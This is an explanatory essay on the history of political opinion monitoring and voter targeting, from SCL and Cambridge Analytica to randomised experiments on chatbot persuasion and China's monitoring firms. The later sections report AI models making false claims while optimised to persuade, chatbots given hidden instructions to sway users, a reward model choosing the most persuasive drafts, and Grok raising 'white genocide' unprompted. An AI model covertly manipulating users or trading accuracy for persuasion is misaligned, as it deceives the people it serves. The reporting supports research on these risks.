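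Vicary's claim was specific, and the broadcasters could easily act on it. Nobody would lose a client over a ban, and The Straight Dope suggests that the advertising industry felt free to denounce the technique because it apparently wasn't working.

### Burdick's "new underworld", 1964

The title of Eugene Burdick's novel *The 480* is also the number of voter types in the Simulmatics model. In a passage that The Saturday Evening Post quotes, Burdick describes a "new underworld" of "innocent and well-intentioned people who work with slide rules and calculating machines". He feared they might rebuild the American political system.

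Burdick was perceptive about the people involved, since most of the academics and analysts who built these tools seem to have thought they were doing something useful. But the passage is vague about what the tools would do to politics, and it proposes no remedy. Newton Minow had asked for a ban in his memo to fellow Democrats, though he also believed that the machine could not work, which made a ban harder to justify. Only the campaigns were in a position to turn such tools down, and they wanted to buy them.

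Burdick was also early. His description fits the voter files of the 2000s better than the computer that inspired it.

### SCL at the arms fair, 2005

One warning came from SCL's own marketing. In September 2005 the journalist Sharon Weinberger visited the company's stand at a London arms fair and described it in Slate. Actors sat at screens in a mock operations centre while a man with a microphone narrated. In one scenario, smallpox breaks out in London, and SCL helps television stations report a fictitious chemical accident, with graphics showing the path of its toxic cloud. People stay indoors, so the virus spreads less, and by SCL's calculation thousands die instead of 10 million. In another scenario, SCL helps a benevolent king seize power temporarily in "Manpurea", a country that reminded Weinberger of Nepal.

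SCL's press release, reprinted in onthewilderside's *Strategic Communication Laboratories shows its operations centre for the first time* (2006), described a centre with three areas called Input, Strategy and Output. These resemble the soda company's cycle, but SCL was selling to governments and promised them "greater access to their citizens during a crisis".

Mark Broughton, SCL's public affairs director, argued that 48 hours of untruth could be justified if it saved enough lives. Michael Schrage, a security adviser at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that a large deception would work only once in a democracy. Broughton said that South Africa and the United Nations had been clients but would not name many others, because disclosure could make the campaigns less effective. SCL was therefore using a trade fair stand to offer services that almost exactly fit the definition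 of influence operations that researchers use now.

Laura Miller passed on the story at PR Watch, a website that follows the public relations industry. Newspapers had already exposed Oakes's centre in Jakarta five years earlier. But SCL had come to the fair to sell to the governments that could have shunned it, and several of them later bought its training.

A reader of Weinberger's article in 2005 could reasonably have concluded that SCL was prepared to deceive the public for a client and would not name most of its clients. The article contains nothing about voters' personal data, so that reader could not have predicted Cambridge Analytica.

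### The Homeland Security grant, 2006

In October 2006 Eric Lipton reported in The New York Times that the US Department of Homeland Security was paying for software to monitor what foreign publications wrote about the United States. The University of Pittsburgh, Cornell University and the University of Utah shared the grant of $2.4 million over three years. Janyce Wiebe, a computer scientist at Pittsburgh, directed the work.

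According to the Mail & Guardian's *US develops software that could track global press* (2006), the researchers had collected more than 270,000 articles published by 180 news sources between June 2001 and May 2002, on subjects including elections in Zimbabwe and the treatment of detainees at Guantánamo. It also says that people had annotated every article by hand, which is hard to believe, since the hand-annotated news collection from Pittsburgh listed in Pang and Lee's survey contains 535 articles.

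Cornell described the project as an effort to separate fact from opinion. *Cornell project seeks to sort facts from opinions* (Steele, 2006) explained that the software would learn from examples of both and tag each piece of information with a level of confidence, depending on its source. "It is a fact that" turned out to be one of the phrases most likely to signal an opinion.

Critics were more concerned about who was paying for the monitoring. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that it could discourage journalists from criticising the United States. The group also asked whether bloggers would count as media, how the department would combine the results with other information, and what rules would prevent misuse.

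In *Opinion Monitoring Software*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2006) wrote that such software could help the government understand how people in other countries saw it. But he added that officials could also use it to track critics and manipulate the media, for example by shutting unfriendly reporters out of briefings. He noticed that the project's coordinator had promised not to monitor American news, although the database included articles from The Miami Herald and The New York Times. This was awkward for a department asking for trust, but the promise could still be true, because researchers can train software on American articles and then use it only on foreign ones.

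Katrina vanden Heuvel (2006) went furthest. Writing in The Nation, she wondered whether officials would confiscate hostile writers' pencils at airport security, and thought the project sounded like preparation for prosecuting "thought crimes".

Wiebe replied that the money would pay for basic research, not for monitoring the world's press. But the department's spokesperson, Christophe Kelly, said that the work would help the department "review statements for sentiments or beliefs" and give its intelligence analysts another resource. When a reporter asked whether the authorities might one day use the software to identify journalists hostile to the United States, Kelly said it was too early to say.

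Nobody is known to have turned this research into an influence tool, and vanden Heuvel's alarm looks exaggerated. EFF's question about rules holds up better because it did not depend on anyone having bad intentions. EFF also asked it while the department was still deciding what it wanted and could have attached conditions to the money. Kelly said that the department was taking "a very hard look" at whether the results would suit its mission, but did not name any rule. Even a strict rule for the department would not have covered other users, since anyone could download Pittsburgh's annotated articles and its list of words that signal opinion from web addresses given in Pang and Lee's survey.

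### Warnings from the researchers themselves

Pang and Lee's 2008 survey included a paragraph on privacy. They suspected most people would see a great difference between a coffee company scanning their public blog for praise of its coffee and a ruling party listening to their phone calls for criticism of officials. They went no further because they did not consider themselves "qualified to speak" on privacy issues.

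The two computer scientists told readers that the problem existed and reasonably admitted the limits of their expertise. But the example changes two things at once, replacing the company with a government and the public blog with a private call. It leaves out a government that scans public blogs, which needs no wiretap and may break no law. Crimson Hexagon's Russian customer was doing much the same six years later.

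Pang and Lee's main worry about manipulation was that companies would post fake praise and so mislead both the software and the people relying on it. They reasoned that companies would bother only if reviews affected sales, so they collected economic studies of the question. Many found an effect, and a few reported firmly that there was none. One study of eBay estimated that 3.46% of the value of sales came from sellers' good reputations, while neutral and negative ratings cost sellers 0.93% of the price. On the $1.6 billion of auctions in the last three months of 2000, that is about $55 million gained and $15 million lost. Pang and Lee left readers to decide whether this was large or small, but concluded that planting reviews would generally take a great deal of effort for "perhaps fairly marginal returns".

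That may be right for a shop selling cameras, but a government or political party does not need to recover its costs from each fake post and may think a one-point shift worth paying for. Pang and Lee also said less about the opposite danger, that people who spread false messages would use the same software to find out which ones worked.

In the University of Cambridge press release for the 2013 study that predicted personal traits from Facebook likes, Michal Kosinski repeated the study's warning that such predictions could threaten "freedom or even life". He also said that users needed transparency and control over their information.

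The release also exaggerated what the method could do. It described the model as "88% accurate for determining male sexuality", but that score came from comparing pairs of men and is a poor measure of how well the model could label individual men.

The 2013 paper "Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior" came with practical advice mainly for users. Thore Graepel of Microsoft Research hoped people would be careful about what they shared, and David Stillwell said he might pay more attention to his privacy settings. Facebook could have done far more, since it made likes public by default at the time.

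According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's complaint against Facebook (SEC, 2019), Cambridge Analytica approached Aleksandr Kogan in January 2014, ten months after the paper appeared. Some of the first people to act on the paper were therefore interested in its method and not its warning. Keeping the paper secret might not have helped much, because the statistics were standard and anyone with enough likes and questionnaires could have repeated the work. Secrecy would also have kept the public from learning what their likes could reveal.

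### What Facebook knew in 2015

In September 2015, employees in Facebook's political advertising group asked colleagues to investigate whether Cambridge Analytica was scraping users' data, meaning collecting it in bulk with software and without permission. One e-mail called the company "sketchy (to say the least)" and said it had got deep into their market, according to CBS News' *Facebook Staff Had Concerns About 'Sketchy' Cambridge Analytica Year Before 2016 Election*.

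The attorney general of the District of Columbia, who was suing Facebook and had fought to publish the e-mails, said they showed employees raising alarms well before the scandal. Facebook's deputy general counsel, Grewal, disagreed. In *Document Holds the Potential for Confusion* (2019), he wrote that the rumour had come from one of Cambridge Analytica's competitors, that it concerned data anyone could see on a public profile, and that an engineer had investigated and found no evidence. He also wrote that Facebook learned of Kogan's sale only in December. SC Magazine noted that Cambridge Analytica was not initially the main subject of the e-mails.

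Grewal seems right about this. The employees suspected the right company, but of a different offence. Kogan had delivered the last of the data by the end of May, so even a thorough investigation in September could have discovered the transfer but not prevented it.

Facebook had other chances to find out. Kogan told the US Senate that he and his business partner, Joseph Chancellor, had each discussed their activities with Facebook, which gave no sign of concern. Kogan had a motive to shift some of the blame, but Facebook confirmed that it had hired Chancellor in November 2015, a month before the story broke.

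The most specific warning was Harry Davies's article in The Guardian on 11 December 2015 about Ted Cruz's presidential campaign. It named the consultancy, its client, the academic who had collected the data and the data's source. Leswing (2015), in *Ted Cruz's Secret Weapon*, summarised the article the same day, including the collection of friends' data without their permission, and pointed out that few federal laws dealt specifically with voter data, which left the matter mainly to Facebook and the campaigns.

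Cruz's campaign kept using the firm. Filings available when the article appeared showed that the campaign had paid it $750,000. The Texas Tribune (2018) puts the eventual total at more than $5.8 million and quotes Cruz as saying the firm had assured the campaign that everything was above board.

Facebook promised "swift action", including bans for companies that misused data, and at first it acted quickly. An employee contacted Kogan and Cambridge Analytica the day the article appeared. Within days both admitted that Kogan had passed on personality scores, which broke Facebook's rules, and the employee told them to delete the data.

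Six months later, in June 2016, Kogan certified that he had also handed over names, birthdays, locations and likes, which contradicted what he and Cambridge Analytica had said in December. Cambridge Analytica did not certify this until April 2017. Between August and November 2016, some of Facebook's political advertising staff could see that the firm was labelling its advertising audiences by personality trait. More than thirty employees, including senior managers, eventually learned that Kogan had broken the rules. Facebook suspended Cambridge Analytica only in March 2018, as newspapers were about to publish a fuller account.

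According to the SEC, Facebook also falsely told reporters in 2017 that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing, and for two years it told investors only that user data might be misused. Facebook paid $100 million, about sixteen hours of its 2018 revenue, to settle the case.

Facebook was at fault after June 2016, even judged by what it knew at the time. In December 2015 it could reasonably have believed that Cambridge Analytica held only scores and would delete them. By June it knew that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica had misled it, it had a rule against what they had done, and it had publicly threatened to ban companies for such behaviour. A ban would have lost it Cambridge Analytica's advertising, whereas the broadcasters who banned Vicary's flashes gave up nothing. A ban in June 2016 might not have affected the election, but Facebook could have told some 30 million Americans two years earlier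 than it did that a consultancy had their data.

### Signs that people could have noticed

Few of these warnings were both precise and early, but an attentive outsider might have looked for five signs that recur in the cases up to 2018. A firm or its tool gains a new type of customer, someone reuses data without the consent of the people it describes, analysis moves from groups to individuals, a firm that monitored opinion starts posting its own messages, and someone keeps the arrangement secret.

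None of these signs proves deception. Most of the companies in the Aberdeen survey that joined the conversations they monitored were presumably just answering customers. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign showed two of the same signs as Cambridge Analytica, but its supporters wrote to their friends openly. Secrecy is a better indicator of deception than the other signs, but outsiders usually discover it last.

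Nearly every case in the table made the news because something had gone wrong or seemed about to. The table therefore can't show how many firms had the same signs but did no harm. "Later" marks what the public learned only afterwards.

| Case | New class of customer | Data reused without consent | From groups to individuals | From listening to posting | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulmatics, 1959–1970 | Defense Department, after campaigns | Old poll answers, without names | No | No | Kennedy's campaign denied using the firm |
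| SCL, 2000–2012 | Politicians and armies, after shops | None known | No | Yes, television commercials in Jakarta | Front organisations, unnamed clients |
| Homeland Security research, 2006 | Intelligence analysts | Published news articles | No | No | Officials would not discuss possible uses |
| Obama's campaign, 2012 | No | Facebook data of supporters' friends | Yes | Yes, by supporters under their own names | Not about the sender |
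| Geofeedia, 2014–2016 | Police (later) | Public posts, from feeds meant for media and brands (later) | Partly, single posts on a map | No | Salespeople told police of a confidential agreement with Facebook (later) |
| Crimson Hexagon, 2014–2018 | Governments (later) | Public posts, with the platforms' consent | No | No | Facebook did not know of some contracts (later) |
| Cambridge Analytica, 2014–2016 | American campaigns | Facebook data of survey-takers' friends (reported December 2015) | Yes | Sold analysis and advertising from the start | Misled survey-takers about what it collected (later) |

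## Tests of whether targeted messages change votes, 2017 to 2026

Many of the people who warned about voter targeting before 2018 assumed that it worked, and the firms selling it said it did. Cambridge Analytica published no data to support the gains it advertised. Randomised experiments, which campaigns already used to estimate uplift, can test such claims. Since 2017, researchers have run them on advertisements, campaign visits and conversations with AI models. Some of these messages change minds, but using personal data about the recipient usually adds little to their effect.

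### Advertisements matched to personality

Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, who had shown in 2013 that Facebook likes reveal something about personality, helped test whether this could be used to sell things. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes three Facebook campaigns. Facebook did not let advertisers target introverts, but it did let them target people who liked particular pages. The researchers therefore searched a database of volunteers' likes and questionnaire scores for the pages with the most introverted and most extraverted fans, and chose ten of each. The introverted pages included "Stargate" and "Computers", and the extraverted pages included "Making People Laugh".

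A British beauty retailer ran advertisements aimed at women for a week, some designed for extraverts and others for introverts, and showed both kinds to both groups. The campaign reached 3.1 million women, and 390 of them bought something. Women who saw an advertisement that matched their presumed personality bought at a rate of about 15 per 100,000, compared with 10 per 100,000 for the rest. The headline claim of up to 50% more purchases is right, but it amounts to about five extra customers per 100,000 women. The matched advertisements did not get more clicks.

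A campaign for a crossword app did the same with openness to experience. Among 84,176 users, those who saw a matching advertisement were 1.31 times as likely to install the app, though nearly all of the gain came from people low in openness. The third campaign promoted a puzzle game to an audience that leaned introverted. Of those who saw "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?", 0.37% installed the game, compared with 0.32% of those who saw the company's usual "Ready? FIRE!" advertisement.

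Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected that these designs could not show that the matching caused the difference. Facebook does not show an advertisement to a random sample of the audience the advertiser picks, because its software looks for people like those who have already responded. If older women clicked on the calm advertisement more often, Facebook would show it mostly to them. If older women also bought more face cream anyway, the calm advertisement would be followed by more sales even if it had persuaded no one.

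In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such software can spoil field studies but thought it very unlikely to explain their results. Their view has some support, because an advertisement that did well with one audience did worse with the other, which general appeal alone cannot explain, and the first two results held after they allowed for age. But they could not see how Facebook chose viewers for each combination of audience and advertisement. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) describes a later test in which two advertisements reached different mixes of people. It says advertisers can use such tests to predict which advertisement will do better on the same platform, but should not assume that the wording caused the difference.

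None of these campaigns asked for votes. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) came closer by testing political advertisements. In four British studies of 440 to 804 people, participants rated how persuasive they found ten advertisements laid out as if on Facebook, and gave higher ratings to the ones that suited their personality. But finding an advertisement persuasive is different from changing one's mind. The paper cites an analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between the two, so such ratings account for only about 17% of the variation in attitudes or intentions.

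### Calls, visits and television advertisements

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 field experiments in which real campaigns had contacted randomly chosen voters, and added nine new ones. In both sets, the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. A likely reason is that most voters already know which party they prefer, and a leaflet gives them little reason to reconsider.

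One exception was Working America, an organisation that canvasses for the labour movement. It ran experiments early in the campaign to find out which kinds of voters its conversations moved, then concentrated on those voters. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, experience and intuition would have. The same groups were still persuadable on the eve of the election. Barack Obama's campaign used this approach, known as the uplift method, in 2012. It requires data from a new experiment on the election in question, which brokers who sell records of magazine subscriptions and cars cannot supply.

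Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) looked for groups of people who were easier to persuade with television advertisements. They tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. An advertisement moved a candidate's rating by about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The effect was about equally small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and inside and outside the contested states. Microtargeting can only help if different people respond differently to the same message, so these results count against it.

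Campaigns now test their own advertisements before they pay to run them. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024, *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*) obtained the full archive of one testing company, Swayable, with 146 experiments on 617 advertisements and over 500,000 respondents. A full archive is valuable because it includes experiments that failed, while researchers tend to publish those that worked. Some advertisements were somewhat more persuasive than others, and the usual theories were poor at predicting which would do best. Testing is therefore worthwhile, mainly for campaigns with enough money to show the best advertisement to many people.

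### What personal data adds

The most direct test of microtargeting compares it with a campaign that shows everybody its best message. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, tested many advertisements on a sample of Americans and trained a model to predict which would work best on each kind of person. They then showed a new sample either the advertisement the model chose for them or one chosen by a simpler strategy. When all the advertisements concerned the same policy, microtargeting did better by 70% or more on average.

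Most of that advantage came from one of the two policies the researchers tested. Choosing by a single attribute also worked as well as choosing by several, which led David Rand, one of them, to tell MIT News, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works." Given the 70% advantage, a fairer summary might be that a little data can help but adding a lot more doesn't. If the useful attribute is party, many American campaigns already have it from voter registration forms, as Eitan Hersh found.

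A language model can write a new message for each person. For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts built a website that passed participants' answers about themselves to OpenAI's GPT-4, which then wrote them a message on one of four political issues. Some of the 8,587 participants instead got a message written without their data. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points on average and the untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that could easily be chance. Giving the model more facts about each person didn't make its messages more persuasive.

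A smaller experiment seems to point the other way. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, with or without their opponent knowing facts such as their age and politics. When GPT-4 had the personal data and was not equally as persuasive as a human opponent, it was the more persuasive 64% of the time. That figure combines the effect of having the data with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a person. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored messages nor conversations were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Their finding about tailoring has held up better than the one about conversation.

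### Conversations with a chatbot

In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* published two studies of political persuasion by chatbots. Hause Lin and colleagues ran the *Nature* experiments before real elections. More than 2,300 Americans each exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). Support for the candidate the model argued for rose by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The model had a larger effect on a candidate's opponents than on supporters, and was more persuasive when it discussed policy rather than personality. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland in 2025 shifted opposition voters by up to 10 points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025).

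About a third of the American effect remained a month later. Most of the models' claims were true, but models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told every model to stick to facts. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

The study in *Science* was much larger, and it separated the things that might make a chatbot persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers varied several factors, often in combination, and estimated how much each one added:

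| Change | Gain in persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of the same model (GPT-4o, March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.5 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message from the same model | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply, added to open models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, against "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
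| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| The same second model, added to commercial models | 0.6 |
| Personal data about the participant | 0.4 |

Personal data was the weakest of these factors. None of the three ways of using it, including training a model on people's demographic and political details, added more than one point. These are averages over everyone, so tailoring could still have a large effect on some small group, but a campaign would have to find that group first.

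The second model, called a reward model, automates the cycle that campaigns and companies run by hand. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations, with records of how far each had moved the participant's opinion. For each reply, the chatbot drafted at least 12 answers, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would shift opinion most. With this help, a model small enough to run on a laptop shifted opinion by about 9 points instead of about 6, as much as a much larger commercial model did. A group that wanted a persuasive chatbot without a commercial company's safeguards could therefore build one cheaply.

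Most of the factors seem to have increased persuasion by adding more checkable claims to the conversation. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values were less persuasive. But the methods that produced more claims also produced more false ones. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a model with every advantage would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be false.

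A model explicitly told to make things up was, if anything, slightly less persuasive than the same model without that instruction, so lying doesn't necessarily persuade better. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of a model's attempts to provide more facts.

### Debaters, canvassers and petitions

In 2025 Chen, Kalla and colleagues found in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that a chatbot was no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. By March 2026 Chen, Kalla and Le had found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that the newest models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

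*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with expert persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers, who had a median of about 10,000 career conversations.

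The AI's advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI reply as briefly and slowly as a person, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. People's sense of whether their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

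When the researchers followed up with participants 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Changing someone's opinion may also be different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions on issues such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. People counted as signing only if they went to a website and entered their name and e-mail address. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

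The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. In the second study, giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their views. It was the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign, though it still increased signatures. Views changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Campaigns would call these persuasion and mobilisation, and they usually keep a separate list of voters for each.

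### A chatbot that argues in passing

Participants in those experiments had all agreed to the conversation, and researchers paid them for it. Outside a survey, few people would spend 15 minutes arguing with a chatbot about taxation. But a company that runs a popular chatbot would not need users' agreement to bring up politics. In May 2025, Grok began to mention a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa to users who had asked about baseball or sinus treatments.

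Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a much subtler form of persuasion. They built a working chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for a month. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these users into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

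The single conversation shifted opinion by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), about ten times the 0.034 shift from the eight weeks of hidden argument. The researchers also treated a question about a payment of $1,500 a month as a ballot proposal. The open conversation shifted this hypothetical vote by 21 percentage points, while the hidden campaign shifted it by 1 point, with a margin of error that includes zero.

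One reason is that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks only a third of the group had come across the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to users' daily news and suggested economic topics to talk about. Even then, 40% never encountered it. But the subject's rarity does not fully explain the result, because people whose usual conversations offered the most openings got more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest and were no more persuaded. A passing remark, typically 54 words, seems much less persuasive than a 212-word argument that the user is attending to.

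Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were a little less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to argue openly to have much effect, and that regulators and customers would notice. That seems right for changes to a chatbot's instructions, which is what they tested. They did not train a model to persuade quietly, as a determined company might, but they did choose an issue on which they expected opinions to be easy to move.

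### From survey answers to votes

Almost all of these studies measured what people told a researcher, often within minutes, rather than how they voted. The follow-ups show that the effect fades, and participants hear one side while voters hear both. A shift of four points on a scale from 0 to 100 also does not mean four votes in every hundred. If every opponent of a candidate moved from 20 to 24, nobody would vote differently. Rand gave a more useful number for Lin's experiments. About one in 25 American participants, and one in 10 in Canada and Poland, reported a change in how they intended to vote, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

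In an invented state where five million people vote, a candidate is about to lose by 20,000 votes. She needs about 10,000 of her opponent's voters to switch to her, because each switch narrows the gap by two votes.

Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. If the effect is half a point, a candidate would have to reach two million voters to gain 10,000 votes (2,000,000 × 0.005 = 10,000). This assumes that the effect lasts until election day and that her opponent does not advertise in response.

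Suppose a candidate who needs to switch 10,000 votes offers voters a chatbot. If one in 25 conversations changes a vote, she needs 250,000 conversations, or 750,000 if they take place a month before the election and only a third of the effect lasts. About 2.5 million voters oppose her. If she invites them all and 5% agree to chat, she gets 125,000 conversations. These would switch 5,000 votes if they took place on the eve of the election, or about 1,700 if they took place a month earlier. The people who accept may also be keen followers of politics, who tend to be the hardest to persuade.

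The owner of a popular chatbot could also help her secretly by giving it hidden instructions. If a million voters in the state used the chatbot regularly and the instructions moved 1% of them, she would gain 10,000 votes, enough to tie the race. Voters would not have to accept an invitation. The 1% is very uncertain, and Velez and colleagues would expect a smaller effect on votes in a prominent election than on opinions about basic income. Even so, a weak method that reaches many voters can match a strong one that few agree to, and both could matter in a close election.

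Turnout is easier to measure than vote choice because American states record who voted. Aggarwal et al. (2023) used those records to test an $8.9 million campaign of social media advertisements against Trump in 2020, in an experiment on two million voters in five contested states. The eight-month campaign had no effect on turnout overall. It raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and lowered it by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump, though the second figure could be due to chance. If the campaign had reached a million people in each group, it would have improved Biden's margin by about 7,000 votes across the five states.

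### Messages from a hidden sender

None of these experiments tested an influence operation. The experiment with hidden chatbot instructions came closest, but its users knew they were in a study and might come across persuasive material. In the others, people knew that someone was trying to persuade them, or at least that they were answering a survey.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. Some first read a warning that it was politically biased, with a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, beside a politician from the party they opposed. The warning made ChatGPT less persuasive, so an operator with an unpopular sponsor has good reason to hide that sponsor. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as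 written by AI did not weaken it. People may care more about a speaker's political side than about whether it is an AI.

In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found that people changed their views after reading a short AI-written message. But their 4,829 participants had signed up to read it, whereas most covert operations post to strangers who can scroll past. An operation's gain from such messages depends on how many people see them, and few people saw those of many exposed operations.

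Some operations have aims that a survey about a single message cannot measure. One might use a hundred personas that agree with one another to make a rare opinion look common, while another tries to keep particular voters at home. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argues that research on digital platforms concentrates on average effects and often neglects the groups that a campaign singles out. The 21-point result from an open conversation therefore doesn't measure the power of a troll farm, and the one-point result from hidden instructions doesn't prove that covert work is harmless.

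## China's public opinion monitoring companies, 2008 to 2026

In China, companies that monitor online opinion sell mainly to the government. Many also sell, as an ordinary part of their business, ways to respond to what people say without revealing who is responding. Crimson Hexagon never publicly offered such a service.

These firms monitor *yuqing*, a Chinese word usually translated as "public opinion". In *Message Control*, a 2020 investigation by the online magazine ChinaFile, the literary scholar Perry Link defines it as roughly what "the people we rule" express about things relevant to that rule. Chinese propaganda departments monitor opinion because they fear what people might do next, whereas a soda company does so to sell more soda.

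### Officials who answer for public opinion

The Chinese Communist Party treats a burst of online anger, which it calls a "public opinion incident", as a failure of government. An incident that gets out of hand can damage the careers of the officials responsible, according to *Outsourcing Influence*, a study of the industry for the German Marshall Fund (Ohlberg, 2026). Local officials also want to keep bad news from reaching their superiors in Beijing.

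Government agencies at first had staff read websites by hand, which was too slow. Hou (2018), a sociologist who interviewed officials and visited monitoring companies, traces the central government's emphasis on collecting online information to 2006. In 2009 the central government encouraged agencies to hand the work to private companies. China's cabinet office, the General Office of the State Council (2013), issued an opinion telling agencies that the public expected them to respond to its concerns and to guide opinion correctly.

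In July 2016 the General Office of the State Council (2016) issued a stricter directive, which ordered government bodies at every level to set up ways to monitor, assess and respond to public opinion about their work. They had to hold a news conference within 24 hours of a major emergency and respond to other matters within 48 hours. Superiors would count these responses in performance appraisals, criticise poor performers in circulars, and summon officials who did nothing. In November the government also required the first official information about a major emergency to be released within five hours, according to Zhejiang Online (2017).

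The directive asked for open answers, such as news conferences, interviews and posts on official accounts. It told officials to be factual and address the public's concerns, and it did not mention commenters using false names. But it gave thousands of offices a deadline they could not meet without knowing what people were saying. Zhejiang Online cites an analysis of more than 600 incidents between January and November 2016, which found that the government responded to 73% of them within 48 hours. The analysis also served as advertising for its source, a branch of People's Daily Online, which sells monitoring.

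ChinaFile collected about 3,100 procurement notices, which describe what government offices want to buy, from January 2007 to August 2020. Propaganda departments were the most common buyers, followed by the police. Others included courts, hospitals, tax offices, universities and a border checkpoint. Most buyers mainly wanted to track what people said about them. The traffic police in the city of Lanzhou, for instance, wanted the whole internet monitored round the clock for mentions of their force. About 40 party and state offices in Beijing each sought their own system. Liucheng, a county in the south, wanted software that would also rank its departments by how much the public liked them.

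### The companies

Hou found more than 900 companies in China's business register that provided services or owned software for internet surveillance, and a product manager told him the real number was over 2,000. *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* (Ong, 2026) puts the industry's value at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. No company dominates the industry, partly because many separate offices buy from local suppliers.

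State media own some of the best-known vendors. People's Daily, Xinhua and China Youth Daily all started monitoring businesses. By 2012, People's Daily Online earned about $29 million a year from monitoring, its second-largest source of income. At first these vendors had little technology of their own and bought it from software companies and universities. But they knew how to interpret central policy and could publish favourable coverage for clients in trouble.

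Beijing TRS Information Technology, one of the larger software companies, is publicly traded and names the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, among its customers, along with several defence units and universities. It offers election forecasts and services for Chinese companies that expand abroad, and it works with Huawei to sell overseas. TRS also has a system for managing online commenters, but Ohlberg found no evidence on whether its military and intelligence customers use it.

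Several other vendors grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organisation, whose institutes set up companies to sell what their scientists develop. Researchers at its Institute of Automation hold shares in one of these companies, Zhongke Wenge, whose chairman said the shares were meant to keep them enthusiastic. *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an article which notes that several American surveillance and propaganda firms also began as academic projects and then pursued government contracts. Simulmatics and Crimson Hexagon both partly fit this description.

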